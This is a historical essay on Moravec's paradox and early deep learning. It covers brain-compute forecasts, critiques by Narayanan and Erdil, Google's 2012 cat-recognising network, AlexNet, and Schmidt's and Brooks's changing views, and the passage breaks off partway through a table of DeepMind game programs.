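In the late 1960s, Minsky and Seymour Papert set out to build a block-stacking robot with a camera and a hand with touch sensors in its fingertips. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky describes the programs they had to add. The camera program sometimes misjudged where a block was, so another program felt for it. They also had to program the robot not to take a block out of the tower it was building and put it on top. People don't need to be told this, and nobody knows exactly how they avoid the mistake. Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

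Rodney Brooks, another MIT roboticist, put some of the blame on the field's choice of problems. He said early researchers took intelligence to mean whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and calculus. They did not count telling a coffee cup from a chair or walking from the bedroom to the living room. In the 1980s Brooks began building robots that sensed and acted without any reasoning.

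The broadest version of the claim comes from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, whom Nick Bostrom quotes in *Superintelligence* (2016). Knuth was struck that AI had succeeded at "essentially everything that requires 'thinking'" and failed at most of what people and animals do without it. The first half is too strong, because founding a company, winning a political struggle and developing a new scientific theory all require thinking, and no program had done them. The successes Knuth had in mind came almost entirely from narrow domains.

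### Why old skills might be harder to copy

Moravec explained the contrast by evolution. His argument has four steps:

1. For hundreds of millions of years, animals that saw and moved well were more likely to survive. Natural selection therefore had time to organise large parts of the brain for seeing and moving, and to do it efficiently.
2. Nearly everyone inherits these abilities and uses them without conscious effort, so people take them for granted and think of them as easy.
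3. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. The brain is not well organised for it, and people find it hard because they are bad at it. Moravec called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought", resting on much older skills.
4. A machine that tries to see is therefore competing with an excellent design, while one that plays chess is competing with a poor one.

Moravec used arithmetic as his example of a task humans are poorly designed for. William Shanks spent several years calculating pi by hand and reached 707 decimal places in 1873, but a mistake spoiled every digit after the 527th. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits. Moravec estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement. The computer is the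 same in all three comparisons, so on his account its apparent strength at arithmetic and its difficulty with blocks mostly reflect how unevenly people perform.

Minsky's and Moravec's explanations imply different remedies. If the trouble is that programmers cannot see what their own minds do, as Minsky thought, a machine that learns from examples might get around it. Moravec thought that old skills take an enormous amount of computing, which would mean programmers need faster computers, and he tried to work out how much faster.

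### From the retina to the whole brain

Nobody could say what most of the brain computes, but researchers understood the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It has about 100 million neurons. They send about a million signals down the optic nerve, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs did a similar job, and Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, counted about 100 computer instructions for each detection:

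100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina, then:

1 billion × 100,000 = 100 trillion instructions a second

In *Mind Children* he had started from the same billion for the retina but scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10 trillion. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than retinal ones. The result depends heavily on the ratio used. His 1998 chapter gives the brain 100 billion neurons, only 1,000 times as many as the retina, and scaling by that ratio would give 1 trillion.

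| Scaling from retina to brain | Factor | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron numbers in the 1998 chapter | 1,000 | 1 trillion |
| Moravec's 1988 estimate | 10,000 | 10 trillion |
| Moravec's 1998 estimate, by volume | 100,000 | 100 trillion |

All three rows assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computation for its size as the retina, an extrapolation Moravec called risky. His figure was for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, and somebody would still have to write those programs or find a way for machines to learn them. A computer running 100 trillion instructions a second would not simulate a brain neuron by neuron. It could run only about 1,000 instructions per neuron each second, probably too few to imitate a cell that can send out 1,000 precisely timed pulses in that time.

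Moravec used the price of computing to estimate when computers would reach a given number of operations a second. For decades AI researchers had worked on machines that ran about a million instructions a second. Such a machine cost around a million dollars in the 1970s and tens of thousands by the mid-1980s. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how he plotted this fall in cost and predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach 10 trillion operations a second in about 2020 or 2030.

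A rough check gives a similar date. In 1991 he put the long-run improvement in machine calculation at a thousandfold every twenty years. Going from a million operations to 10 trillion at about the same price is a ten-million-fold improvement, which takes about 47 years at that rate. Counting from the mid-1980s, that gives the early 2030s.

Because the improvement compounds, at a rate of a thousandfold every twenty years, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by less than seven years. In the 1990s Moravec raised the requirement tenfold and cut the price of the target machine to $1,000. His date stayed at about 2030 because the cost of computing had started to fall faster. The abstract of his 1998 paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* predicts that cheap machines will have the necessary hardware in the 2020s.

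His earlier dates had depended on somebody funding the work. In 1974 he thought an Apollo-scale effort could connect a million chips and reach a trillion operations in about ten years. By the end of the decade no such programme was in sight, and he hoped for a supercomputer in about twenty years, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. The price of ordinary computers turned out to be a better basis for forecasts than the hope of a large project.

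Ege Erdil reached a similar figure by another method in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), written for the research group Epoch AI. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires between 1 and 100 times a second on average. Counting each firing as roughly one operation gives between 100 trillion and 10,000 trillion operations a second. Moravec's 1998 estimate is at the bottom of that range. Erdil compares the brain's raw processing power to that of a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip. As far as anyone can check it against a brain, the hardware forecast has therefore held up well.

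A mind needs software as well as hardware. Moravec's adviser at Stanford, John McCarthy, thought that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins" worth. Moravec expected the software to come from robotics, by retracing the evolution of animals. In *The Universal Robot* he predicted that robots with the abilities of reptiles would clean bathrooms and cook meals in 2000 to 2010. Robots that learned like small mammals would follow in the 2010s, and robots that simulated their surroundings in the 2020s. In the 2030s engineers would combine these robots with reasoning programs, which the rest of the AI industry would have improved by then.

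The first stage soon fell behind schedule. In the preface to his 1998 book, Moravec conceded that there were still no mobile robots to help around the house, because the early cleaning and security robots had not attracted customers. Learning did become central to AI, but in programs without bodies, and Moravec had misjudged the method. In 1991 he listed neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, among 1980s fads that produced showcase demonstrations and then stalled on real problems.

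### "AI-complete" problems

Some researchers suspected that seeing and talking were hard for another reason, namely that each required all the rest of intelligence. They called such problems *AI-complete*, after *NP-complete*, computer science's term for a family of problems so closely related that a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all. Stuart Shapiro's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* defines an area as AI-complete if solving it is equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program. The entry *AI-complete* in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, calls such problems "just too hard". Its two examples are matching human vision and matching human use of language.

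Language is on the list because people can put nearly all their knowledge into words. Understanding an ordinary sentence may depend on any part of that knowledge, so a program that understood every sentence would need all of it, as Cyc's staff had found when they looked for what encyclopedias leave out. Vision is on the list for a similar reason. Explaining why a man in a photograph is running towards a bus requires some idea of buses, timetables and being late, although finding the edges in the photograph takes no general intelligence. Shapiro's claim depends on taking "interpreting" an image "broadly enough" to include such explanations.

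Mathematicians have proved that a solution to one NP-complete problem can be converted into a solution to another. Nobody had such a proof for vision or language. The evidence was that every attempt to solve them had failed. In 2003 the Jargon File still attributed all the failures to the amount of context needed.

AI-completeness also fits poorly with Moravec's claim. Shapiro's list includes reasoning, problem solving and learning alongside vision, language and robotics, so it does not separate old skills that are hard for machines from newer ones that are easy. If vision were AI-complete, the first machine to see as well as a person could also do everything else, and the gap would close all at once. But machines learned to name the objects in photographs while they were still poor at most other things. A defender of the idea can reply that naming objects is only part of vision. That may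 be true, but it means that a forecaster cannot tell in advance how much of a task will need general intelligence.

### A pattern that selection could produce

The computer scientist Allen Newell objected to the general claim in 1983, five years before *Mind Children*. He called it a "myth" that higher reasoning was relatively easy to automate and the abilities people share with animals very difficult. In January 2026 Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made a more detailed case against the claim in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay in his newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. He points out that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for machines, and check whether the tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for machines.

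Narayanan argues that researchers ignore half of the tasks such a sample would contain. Judging a picture's brightness is easy for both people and machines, so programmers handle it and nobody writes about it. Predicting hit songs is hard for both, and serious researchers mostly avoid it because there is almost no progress to report. Researchers talk about the tasks that are easy for only one of the two, such as playing soccer for people and searching the web for machines.

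Suppose a complete list had 100 tasks, divided equally:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 25, such as judging brightness | 25, such as playing soccer |
| Hard for people | 25, such as searching the web | 25, such as predicting hit songs |

Half of the tasks that are easy for people are easy for machines, and so are half of the tasks that are hard for people. Knowing how hard people find a task therefore says nothing about the machine. Calling the top row a and b and the bottom row c and d, the correlation is

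(ad − bc) ÷ √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) = (625 − 625) ÷ 2,500 = 0

Now leave out the tasks that are easy for both and those that are hard for both, so that a and d become zero:

(0 − 625) ÷ 625 = −1

The result is a perfect reversal, produced entirely by leaving tasks out.

The equal counts are invented, and the true ones are unknown. The true counts may not be well defined, because "judging brightness" could be one task or a thousand, depending on how you count. So Narayanan's argument shows only that selection could create the whole pattern.

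Selection also explains the early history less well. Minsky and Papert were surprised that building with blocks was hard for machines, so they had not chosen the task for that reason. Their surprise suggests that at least some researchers expected the same tasks to be hard for machines as for people.

The table also shows a problem with using the paradox for forecasting, one that does not depend on what researchers like to study. A forecaster wants to know which tasks machines will master next. All the tasks they cannot yet do are in the right-hand column, and people find half of those easy and half hard. Even if the paradox correctly described which tasks machines had already mastered, it would not by itself show the order in which they will master the rest.

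### Is reasoning really the easy part?

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. As evidence that reasoning was easy for machines, Moravec praised programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s planner that could work out how to stack blocks in a required order. These programs worked in narrow domains with fully specified rules and broke down outside them. Reasoning in an open-ended domain needs common sense, which is supposed to be hard for machines. MYCIN's answer to the cholera case had the same weakness.

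Moravec accepted that abstract thought relies on older skills. Narayanan argues that abstract thought may not be a separate skill that a machine could acquire without them. If so, how recently it evolved is weak evidence of how hard it is to build, because a machine would need the older skills too.

He suggests two other limits on machine reasoning that have little to do with biology. One is the lack of a reliable check. A chess program can play millions of games and get the result of each immediately, but nothing can judge millions of legal arguments as quickly and reliably. The other is a lack of knowledge about the world, because reasoning cannot make up for what medicine has not yet discovered.

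Progress in computer vision counts against treating the paradox as permanent. Vision was a standard example of the paradox until about 2012, when neural networks running on graphics chips greatly improved object recognition. Machines caught up quickly even though sight had evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Narayanan adds that researchers had largely worked out the underlying scientific ideas by the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared.

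This damages the slogan more than it damages Moravec's computing argument. He had said that vision was hard because computers were far too slow for it, and they became good at it after they got much faster. By his reasoning, "difficult or impossible" described the machines of 1988 and would stop being true with faster computers. People who later repeated the paradox as a general law about machines left out the part of his argument that implied the difficulty was temporary.

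### Erdil's ranking of jobs

Erdil defends a revised version of the claim. He starts by noting that AI systems in 2024 already used at least as much computing as a brain, and far more data. If a brain performs 100 trillion to 10,000 trillion operations a second, it performs about 10²³ to 10²⁵ in its first thirty years, which is similar to or less than the number used to train the largest models. If people still do better at some tasks, the brain must have better algorithms for them, and evolution is the obvious candidate for their source.

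Moravec wrote that evolution had encoded a billion years of experience in the brain. But the human genome has about three billion base pairs, which hold less than a gigabyte of information, while recording the strengths of 100 trillion synapses at one byte each would take about 100,000 gigabytes. The genome therefore could not store everything an adult knows, and Erdil thinks evolution instead improved the brain's structure and its way of learning.

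Erdil expects a skill to be hard for machines only if natural selection had a long time to work on it and being better at it brought a large advantage. Basic communication is old, but an animal that communicates well gains little if the others don't, and computers exchange information much faster than people do. Fluent language is recent, so Erdil is not surprised that chatbots arrived before autonomous robots. His version does better here than the simpler one based on effort. People follow conversations effortlessly, so the simpler version would have put that skill among the last for machines to acquire.

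Erdil also proposes estimating how much evolution has optimised a skill from how much better the best people are at it than the average person. A small gap suggests heavy optimisation, because strong selection leaves people much alike. For example, nobody's metabolism is ten times more efficient than other people's, but one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. Erdil thinks people misjudge difficulty because they call a task hard when the best performers are far ahead of everyone else. His rule is that the wider the gap between average and best performers with the same amount of training, the sooner machines will do the task.

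He used these ideas and the amount of available training data to predict which work AI would automate earlier and which later. He called these predictions speculative.

| Erdil's forecast, December 2024 | Work | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research | Recent skill, large differences between people |
| Earlier | Software engineering | Recent skill, plenty of data |
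| Earlier | Novels, music and digital art | Plenty of data, little effect on survival |
| Earlier, but as help for managers | Parts of senior management that people can do remotely | Recent skill, large differences, but little data |
| Later | Car repair, plumbing, surgery | Heavy demands on perception and dexterity |

Driving does not fit his ranking well. It depends heavily on perception and on reacting to moving objects, yet Narayanan wrote in January 2026 that self-driving cars were already on the roads and much safer than human drivers. Driving was not easy to automate, since it took more than fifteen years of testing on public roads, but this happened before office work was automated. Robots' uneven progress with household and manual tasks fits Erdil's expectations better.

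Even where the ranking turns out right, evolution may not be the reason. Narayanan's point about reliable checks would also put mathematics and software near the top, because a computer can check a proof and tests can show whether a program runs. Erdil's second factor, data, favours software too. The two explanations lead to different predictions for a skill that is recent in evolutionary terms but hard to check, such as deciding which scientific question is worth asking. Erdil's argument implies that machines would acquire this skill early, whereas a shortage of reliable checks would delay it.

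The evidence supports a weaker claim than Moravec's paradox: how hard people find a task is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. If the order of difficulty were simply reversed for machines, a forecaster could still use the human order to make predictions. The weaker claim rules that out, along with the mistake some of the field's founders made of assuming that what is hard for people is also hard for machines. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who co-wrote the 1956 logic program, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Programs could already prove theorems, so the hardest part seemed to be done. It would be equally wrong to assume that a machine that cannot yet fold laundry must be far from running a laboratory.

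## 2012 to 2017: the network that found cats, and the remark about it

In June 2012 researchers from Google and Stanford University presented a program that had learned to respond to pictures of cats without being told which pictures contained one. Newspapers and blogs reported it widely, often as a joke about the internet. In one version, a machine studies the whole internet and learns only to recognise cats, which makes AI sound very far from matching people. The researchers had asked a narrower question, whether a machine could learn part of an effortless skill from unlabelled pictures.

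Dean and Ng (2012), in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, explained that a program for telling cars from motorcycles normally needed tens of thousands of pictures that people had already labelled "car" or "motorcycle". This was a milder form of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Nobody had to state a rule, because people can label a picture without knowing how they recognise what is in it, but labelling so many pictures still took a lot of work.

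### How the network learned without labels

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) describe the experiment in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They took one random frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, as a colour picture of 200 by 200 pixels. Their neural network had about a billion adjustable connections, when other large networks had around 10 million. They estimated that the human visual cortex was still a million times larger than their network.

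The network had three stages, and each stage had three layers:

1. In the *filtering* layer, each neuron responds to a pattern in one small area. In the first stage that area is 18 by 18 pixels, and the pattern might be an edge.
2. In the *pooling* layer, each neuron combines a 5 by 5 neighbourhood of filters by squaring their outputs, adding the squares and taking the square root. It responds whichever of those filters is active, so a small shift in the picture changes little.
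3. The *normalisation* layer subtracts the average activity nearby and divides by how much that activity varies, which makes differences in lighting and contrast matter less.

The second stage takes the first stage's output as its input image, and the third takes the second's, so later neurons can respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

Without labels, the training needed some other measure of success. Le and colleagues had each stage compress its input into features and then rebuild the input from them. For an input x, training adjusts the connections to make this quantity as small as possible:

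‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

W₁ turns the input into features and W₂ turns the features back into an input, so the first term measures how much the reconstruction differs from the original. The second term penalizes every active group of features. Hⱼ adds up the squared activity in group j, ε is a small constant, and λ, which the researchers set at 0.1, sets the weight of the penalty.

Because of the square root, the penalty is smaller when activity is concentrated in a few groups. Suppose the squared activity adds up to 16. If it is all in one group, the penalty is √16 = 4, but if it is spread evenly over four groups, the penalty is 4 × √4 = 8. The network does best when it can rebuild the picture from a few active groups, which favours features that stand for patterns found in many pictures, such as the layout of a cat's face.

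Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. Five copies of the network, each spread across 169 machines, trained on a fifth of the pictures each and exchanged updates. The researchers gave the network no labels during training, but they had given it a substantial starting point by choosing its layers, its objective and the source of the pictures.

### Finding the cat neuron

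Nothing in the trained network was labeled "cat", so the researchers had to test which neurons responded to cats. Andrew Ng, the Stanford professor who led the work with Google's Jeff Dean, said in a radio interview carried by WUOT (2012) that they had asked themselves what appears often on YouTube and thought of cats. He explained in Public Radio East's *A Massive Google Network Learns To Identify Cats* (2012) that they then showed the network pictures of cats and of other things, and looked for a neuron that responded strongly only to the cats.

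Le and colleagues first used labels when they tested the network, on 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 other pictures. For each neuron, they tried 20 evenly spaced cut-offs between its lowest and highest output, counted every picture above the cut-off as a cat, and recorded the best accuracy. They did the same for human faces and human bodies. In all three tests, 64.8% of the pictures did not show the target, so a program that always answered "no" would score 64.8%.

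| Accuracy (%) | Always "no" | Best neuron before training | Best simple filter | Best neuron after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces | 64.8 | 67.0 | 74.0 | 81.7 |
| Human bodies | 64.8 | 66.5 | 68.1 | 76.7 |
| Cat faces | 64.8 | 66.0 | 67.8 | 74.8 |

The cat neuron was wrong about one picture in four and had the lowest score of the three. That score is slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the best neuron using the same pictures on which they scored it. This explains little of the result, though, since the best neuron in the untrained network, picked the same way, reached only 66.0%. The simple filters were 100,000 patches from the training pictures, compared directly with the test pictures, and the best of them reached 67.8%. Computing power alone doesn't explain the result either, because older learning methods, running on 1,000 machines for the same three days,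 got no higher than 68.5% on cats.

The researchers also removed every training picture in which a standard program found a face, then retrained the network. Its best score on faces fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, below that of the best simple filter. The network had learned to detect faces because its training pictures contained them. By the same logic, it learned to detect cats because YouTube videos contained cats, and training on ten million frames of traffic would presumably have taught it to detect other things.

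A harder test used ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that people had sorted into about 22,000 categories. The researchers added a classifier for each category and trained the whole network on labelled photographs. The network then named the right category 15.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier result and less than 0.005% for random guessing.

The first phase, without labels, was a form of pretraining, or training a model on a large general body of data before training it for particular tasks. It used pictures from ImageNet as well as YouTube. A network that skipped this phase and learned only from the labelled photographs still reached 13.6%. About 4.3 points of the 6.5-point improvement therefore came from training a large network on labelled photographs, and only 2.2 from the unlabelled learning that made the headlines.

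### AlexNet

A few months later, a network trained entirely on labelled photographs did even better. On 30 September 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their adviser Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, released the results of this network, now called AlexNet.

| | Cat network | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Main training data | 10 million unlabelled video frames | About 1.2 million labelled photographs |
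| Hardware | 16,000 processor cores | Two graphics cards |
| Training time | Three days | Five to six days |
| Adjustable numbers | About 1 billion | 60 million |
| Accuracy on ImageNet's 2009 collection, about 10,000 categories | 19.2% | 32.6% |

The last row compares the cat network, after further training on labelled photographs, with a slightly enlarged AlexNet. The two groups' test pictures were not identical, but the difference in results is still large. In ImageNet's annual contest, a program could give five answers for each photograph, chosen from a list of 1,000 categories. AlexNet's five answers missed the right category 15.3% of the time, and the runner-up's missed it 26.2% of the time.

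AlexNet needed fewer adjustable numbers partly because it used the same filters across the whole picture, so what it learned about an edge in one corner applied everywhere else. The cat network learned separate filters for each part of the picture, which Le and colleagues defended as more flexible and closer to biology.

For the next few years, image recognition mostly followed AlexNet in using labelled photographs and graphics chips. Google hired AlexNet's three creators in 2013. The cat project began at X, a Google laboratory, which credits the project's team with a central part in bringing deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) from universities into commercial products. But X is describing its own success, and AlexNet deserves at least as much credit.

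By 2015 a Microsoft network had cut the contest error to 3.6%, compared with about 5% for a person who had practised the task. The contest involved sorting photographs into 1,000 fixed categories, so the network was still far from seeing as well as people do. But this progress took three years, and the network was tiny compared with a visual cortex. The millionfold difference in size between the cat network and the brain had been a poor guide to how soon a network would match a person at this task.

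### From video frames to "the internet"

John Markoff of the New York Times wrote the best-known report of the experiment, which the Taipei Times (2012) reprinted. Markoff described 16,000 processors that the researchers "turned loose on the Internet to learn on its own", and only in the next sentence explained that the network saw images from YouTube videos. Others shortened the story further:

- SmartPlanet's *Google brain simulator teaches itself to recognize cats* made it a riddle, in which 16,000 computers loose on the internet learn to recognise cats.
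- The Mary Sue's *Google Brain Simulation Is Shown The Internet, Can Now Identify Cats* put the whole internet in its headline, though the article gave the true number of images.
- The Technium's *I See Cats*, by the writer Kevin Kelly, began with an AI that "discovered cats on the internet" and reduced the 10 million pictures to one million.

According to Smithsonian Magazine's *One Step Closer to a Brain*, the cats got most of the attention at the time and drew many jokes. But "the point wasn't to find a cat", Ng told NPR, as quoted in Scientific American's *YouTube Exposure Means Network Knows Cats*. Cats were one thing the researchers happened to look for.

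The strongest version, in which a system studies the whole internet and learns only to recognise cats, has no clear author. It seems to condense headlines such as these, and both of its claims are wrong. The network's 10 million pictures would run for about 111 hours at 25 frames a second, a tiny fraction of YouTube, and they contained no text. The network also learned to recognise more than cats. The researchers looked for three things and found all three, but their tests did not show everything it had learned. io9's *How artificial intelligences will see us* reported that it had also learned to recognise some "weirder things".

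The best-documented version comes from Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, who spoke at a Financial Times event in New York in December 2014. According to Donnelly's *Google chairman blasts "misguided" AI concerns*, Schmidt was answering worries about machines taking people's jobs. He compared AI to the mechanical loom, which had caused upheaval but left people better off, and claimed that wages rise when computers arrive. He then said that a neural network fed 11,000 hours of YouTube videos had "discovered the concept of 'cat'", and that he was not sure what to say about that, "except that's where we are".

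Other reporters gave the talk a different slant. Business Insider India's *Google's Eric Schmidt Snarks At The Idea That Killer Robots Will Decimate* (2014), dated 10 December, presented it as an answer to people afraid of killer robots. The talk was meant to reassure people, and Schmidt mentioned the cats as a joke. The article quotes him calling these "fears" normal, while Donnelly's version of the quote says "concerns", although both articles drew on the same Wired report. Neither reports him giving a timeline.

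His 11,000 hours do not match the published experiment. Spread over 10 million videos, they come to about four seconds each, but the network was trained on a single frame from each video. The joke was also an outdated measure of the capability gap in December 2014, because "where we are" referred to a result from June 2012. In 2014 a Google network won the ImageNet contest with an error of 6.7%, and that November Google researchers described a system that wrote captions for photographs.

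### Schmidt changes his mind

Schmidt continued to reassure audiences. Roberts (2016), in *Google's Schmidt Says Computers Not a Threat to Humans or Jobs*, reports a talk he gave at Columbia University about a week after a Google program beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. Schmidt pointed out that teams of people had spent two years on that program. He thought AI was good at solving problems once humans had done the hard work of defining them.

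In February 2017, Eric Schmidt told a security conference in San Francisco that he had been "proven completely wrong" about AI. According to Hackett (2017), in *Alphabet's Eric Schmidt*, Schmidt had doubted that machine learning would improve with scale or extend beyond specialised tasks, and the cat experiment changed everything. Schmidt said one might have expected a machine to discover set theory, but it was "the discovery of cats on YouTube".

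Eddy's account of the same talk, in *Eric Schmidt*, is a little different. Schmidt traced his doubts to his time as a doctoral student, when AI was fashionable and then slumped, and said that the cats had left him "very upset". Eddy presents them as more a disappointment than a revelation. Both reporters say Schmidt admitted that he had seen early results in machine learning and wrongly assumed they would not scale.

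Schmidt used the same experiment in 2014 to show how far AI had got and in 2017 to show that he had misjudged how fast it could move. Both remarks can be true, because a machine that finds cats in video frames is a long way from general intelligence but may also be the first product of a method that is about to get much better.

However, one experiment at one size is weak evidence of that. Most people had better grounds for believing it by 2017, after five years of falling error rates. In 2012 Ng doubted that researchers could simply take the existing algorithms "and run them bigger". His gut feeling was that they did not yet have the right algorithm. He was about half right, because later language models were far bigger but also used a different design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017.

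Schmidt's view changed gradually. In 2017 he still thought general AI was decades away and said people did not yet face the question of robot uprisings. But in December 2024, ten years after the joke in New York, he said that when AI starts to improve itself, people will have to think seriously about unplugging it (Confino, 2024, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*).

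### Brooks: sorting cats without knowing what a cat is

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who in the 1980s had built robots that did not reason, drew a more careful argument from the cat-finding network. He had co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and by 2014 was running another robot company. That November he published *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) on Robohub, in answer to public figures who feared that AI would turn against people.

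Brooks accepted that deep learning was a real advance. His complaint was that people mistook one part of intelligence for the whole. A network might form a category that matched the cats in a set of videos, but it would not know what makes a cat different from a dog, or that cats and dogs are more like each other than either is like a salamander. He named several other abilities that deep learning did not supply:

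- having intentions, goals or wants;
- explaining how it knows something;
- working out what follows from what it knows;
- judging when that knowledge applies;
- working out what would follow if it were false.

The Roomba, one of Brooks's own products, finds its way round furniture, avoids falling down stairs and circles over a patch of floor when it detects dirt rattling in its suction system. But it has no concept of a house and does not distinguish a person from a table leg, whereas even a sheep treats humans as a special kind of thing. Brooks saw no easy way to add such knowledge, and he pointed out that decades of work on Cyc had not produced a program with even a simple understanding of the world.

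Brooks argued that more computing power would not supply it either. Winged aircraft had existed for over a century before researchers got one to land on a branch, as birds do. Faster computers helped, but someone also had to work out the mathematics of stalling wings. An AI capable of deliberate malice would need a direct understanding of the world, dexterous hands and a deep understanding of people, and he thought each of these required "much harder innovations" than the landing. He expected the work to take thousands of scientists and engineers "most likely, centuries". He thought that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years.

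The same essay cites a review of 95 earlier forecasts of human-level AI, which found that experts did no better than non-experts. Brooks concluded that everyone is guessing. That is a fair objection to people who were sure AI was 20 years away, but it applies equally to estimates that it is centuries away.

A Slate Star Codex post, which its author labelled uninformed speculation, described two ways to interpret networks that recognise things. An engineer would see recognition as one tool among many, and a program with goals that could use the tool would still have to come from some other design. A biologist would notice that the brain uses similar cells throughout and that evolution built thinking and motivation partly out of older sensory systems. On that view, a machine that sees the way the brain does is a large clue to the brain's other abilities.

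Brooks reasoned like the engineer, while the blog's author leaned towards the biologist and found it more alarming for machines to beat people at recognising faces than at chess, because human face recognition had evolved over such a long time. This is close to Moravec's paradox, used here as a reason to expect faster progress once machines begin to master the skills they find hard.

### Brooks's list in 2026

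Brooks's point about salamanders was already partly out of date. In 2013 a Google group including Dean and several others from the cat project had connected an image network to a map of word meanings that a program had learned from Wikipedia. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog", lie close together on the map. When the combined system misnamed a photograph, it tended to name something related. Current models can also explain that cats and dogs are both mammals and carnivores, while a salamander is an amphibian.

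Current language models can also handle most questions about consequences. For example, they can infer that cold-blooded cats would bask more, eat less and struggle in cold winters. They can also write proofs by contradiction, a stricter version of the same exercise, which assume that a statement is false and derive something impossible. They are less dependable at judging when their knowledge applies, since, like MYCIN, they sometimes state a wrong answer as confidently as a right one.

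Explanations are harder to score than labels, because a model that has labelled a photograph "cat" can cite the whiskers and slit pupils without having used them to reach the label. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how one of their models added two-digit numbers and found that it combined a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one.

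Current models often fail Brooks's test if an explanation must report the real process. People also fail it when they recognise a face, as Polanyi had observed. Machines have turned out to be useful without passing it.

Of Brooks's doubts, the one about goals looked strongest in 2014, because an image classifier does nothing until someone gives it a picture. Developers have since trained language models with rewards for completing tasks, and the resulting agents can work towards an assigned goal for hours, choosing the intermediate steps and changing course when one fails. It is still unclear whether they *want* anything in Brooks's sense, but employers mostly need to know whether an agent will finish the job.

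This development fits the biologist's view better than the engineer's. Ordinary program code still runs the agent's tools and passes it the results, but the network that interprets the task also selects the next action. Researchers did not have to invent a separate motivation system and connect the recogniser to it.

Brooks described the machines of 2014 accurately, but he was wrong to treat each missing ability as a separate invention, like landing an aircraft on a branch, and so to expect that a long list of them would take a long time. Several of the abilities emerged together in the same models, most of them within about ten years. Pretraining on unlabelled data had added only 2.2 points to the cat network's ImageNet score, but it laid much of the groundwork for these models once researchers applied it to text.

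His forecast has not technically failed. It covered dexterous hands as well as understanding, and robots still have trouble with hands. The 30 years he gave for a lizard also run until 2044. But machines now have most of the abilities whose absence made a wait of centuries seem plausible, so anyone who still expects one that long needs other reasons.

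## 2016 to 2026: what a learning system must start with

Even the network that found cats without labels relied on choices its designers had made. Every learning system needs such choices, because examples alone cannot settle what to predict in a case nobody has seen. Suppose a lamp has two switches, and two learners have watched three of the four possible settings:

| Left switch | Right switch | Lamp |
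|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Off |
| Up | Down | On |
| Down | Up | On |
| Up | Up | Not yet seen |

Learner A expects the lamp to be on whenever at least one switch is up, so it predicts "on" for the last setting. Learner B expects each flip to reverse the lamp, as with the two switches on a staircase, so it predicts "off". Both expectations fit every setting the learners have seen.

In 1996, David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, proved a general version of this, now called a *no-free-lunch theorem*. If every possible rule is equally likely, all learners do equally well on average in cases they have not seen. For example, a lamp with ten switches has 1,024 settings. After a learner has seen 1,000 of them, 24 remain, and 2²⁴ rules (about 17 million) fit what it has seen. For any unseen setting, half of these rules turn the lamp on and half turn it off, so any prediction has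 a 50% chance of being right.

In the real world, some rules are more likely than others. Most lamps have simple wiring, so a learner that tries simple rules first will beat chance on them. That advantage comes from a preference the learner had before seeing any examples. Wolpert's proof does not establish how detailed the preference must be. It could be as general as "try simple rules first" or as specific as "solid objects do not pass through each other".

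### Four game programs, each with less human knowledge

There is good evidence on how little a designer has to put into a learning system for a narrow domain. Between 2016 and 2019 DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, built four game-playing programs, each given less human knowledge than the one before.

| Program | Removed | Kept | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | – | Human games, hand-chosen features, rules, tree search | Beat Lee Sedol, a leading Go professional, 4–1 |
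| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games, hand-chosen features | Rules, symmetries of Go, tree search | Beat the version that had played Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Symmetries, most tuning for a particular game | Rules, tree search | Beat AlphaGo Zero 60–40, and top chess and shogi programs |
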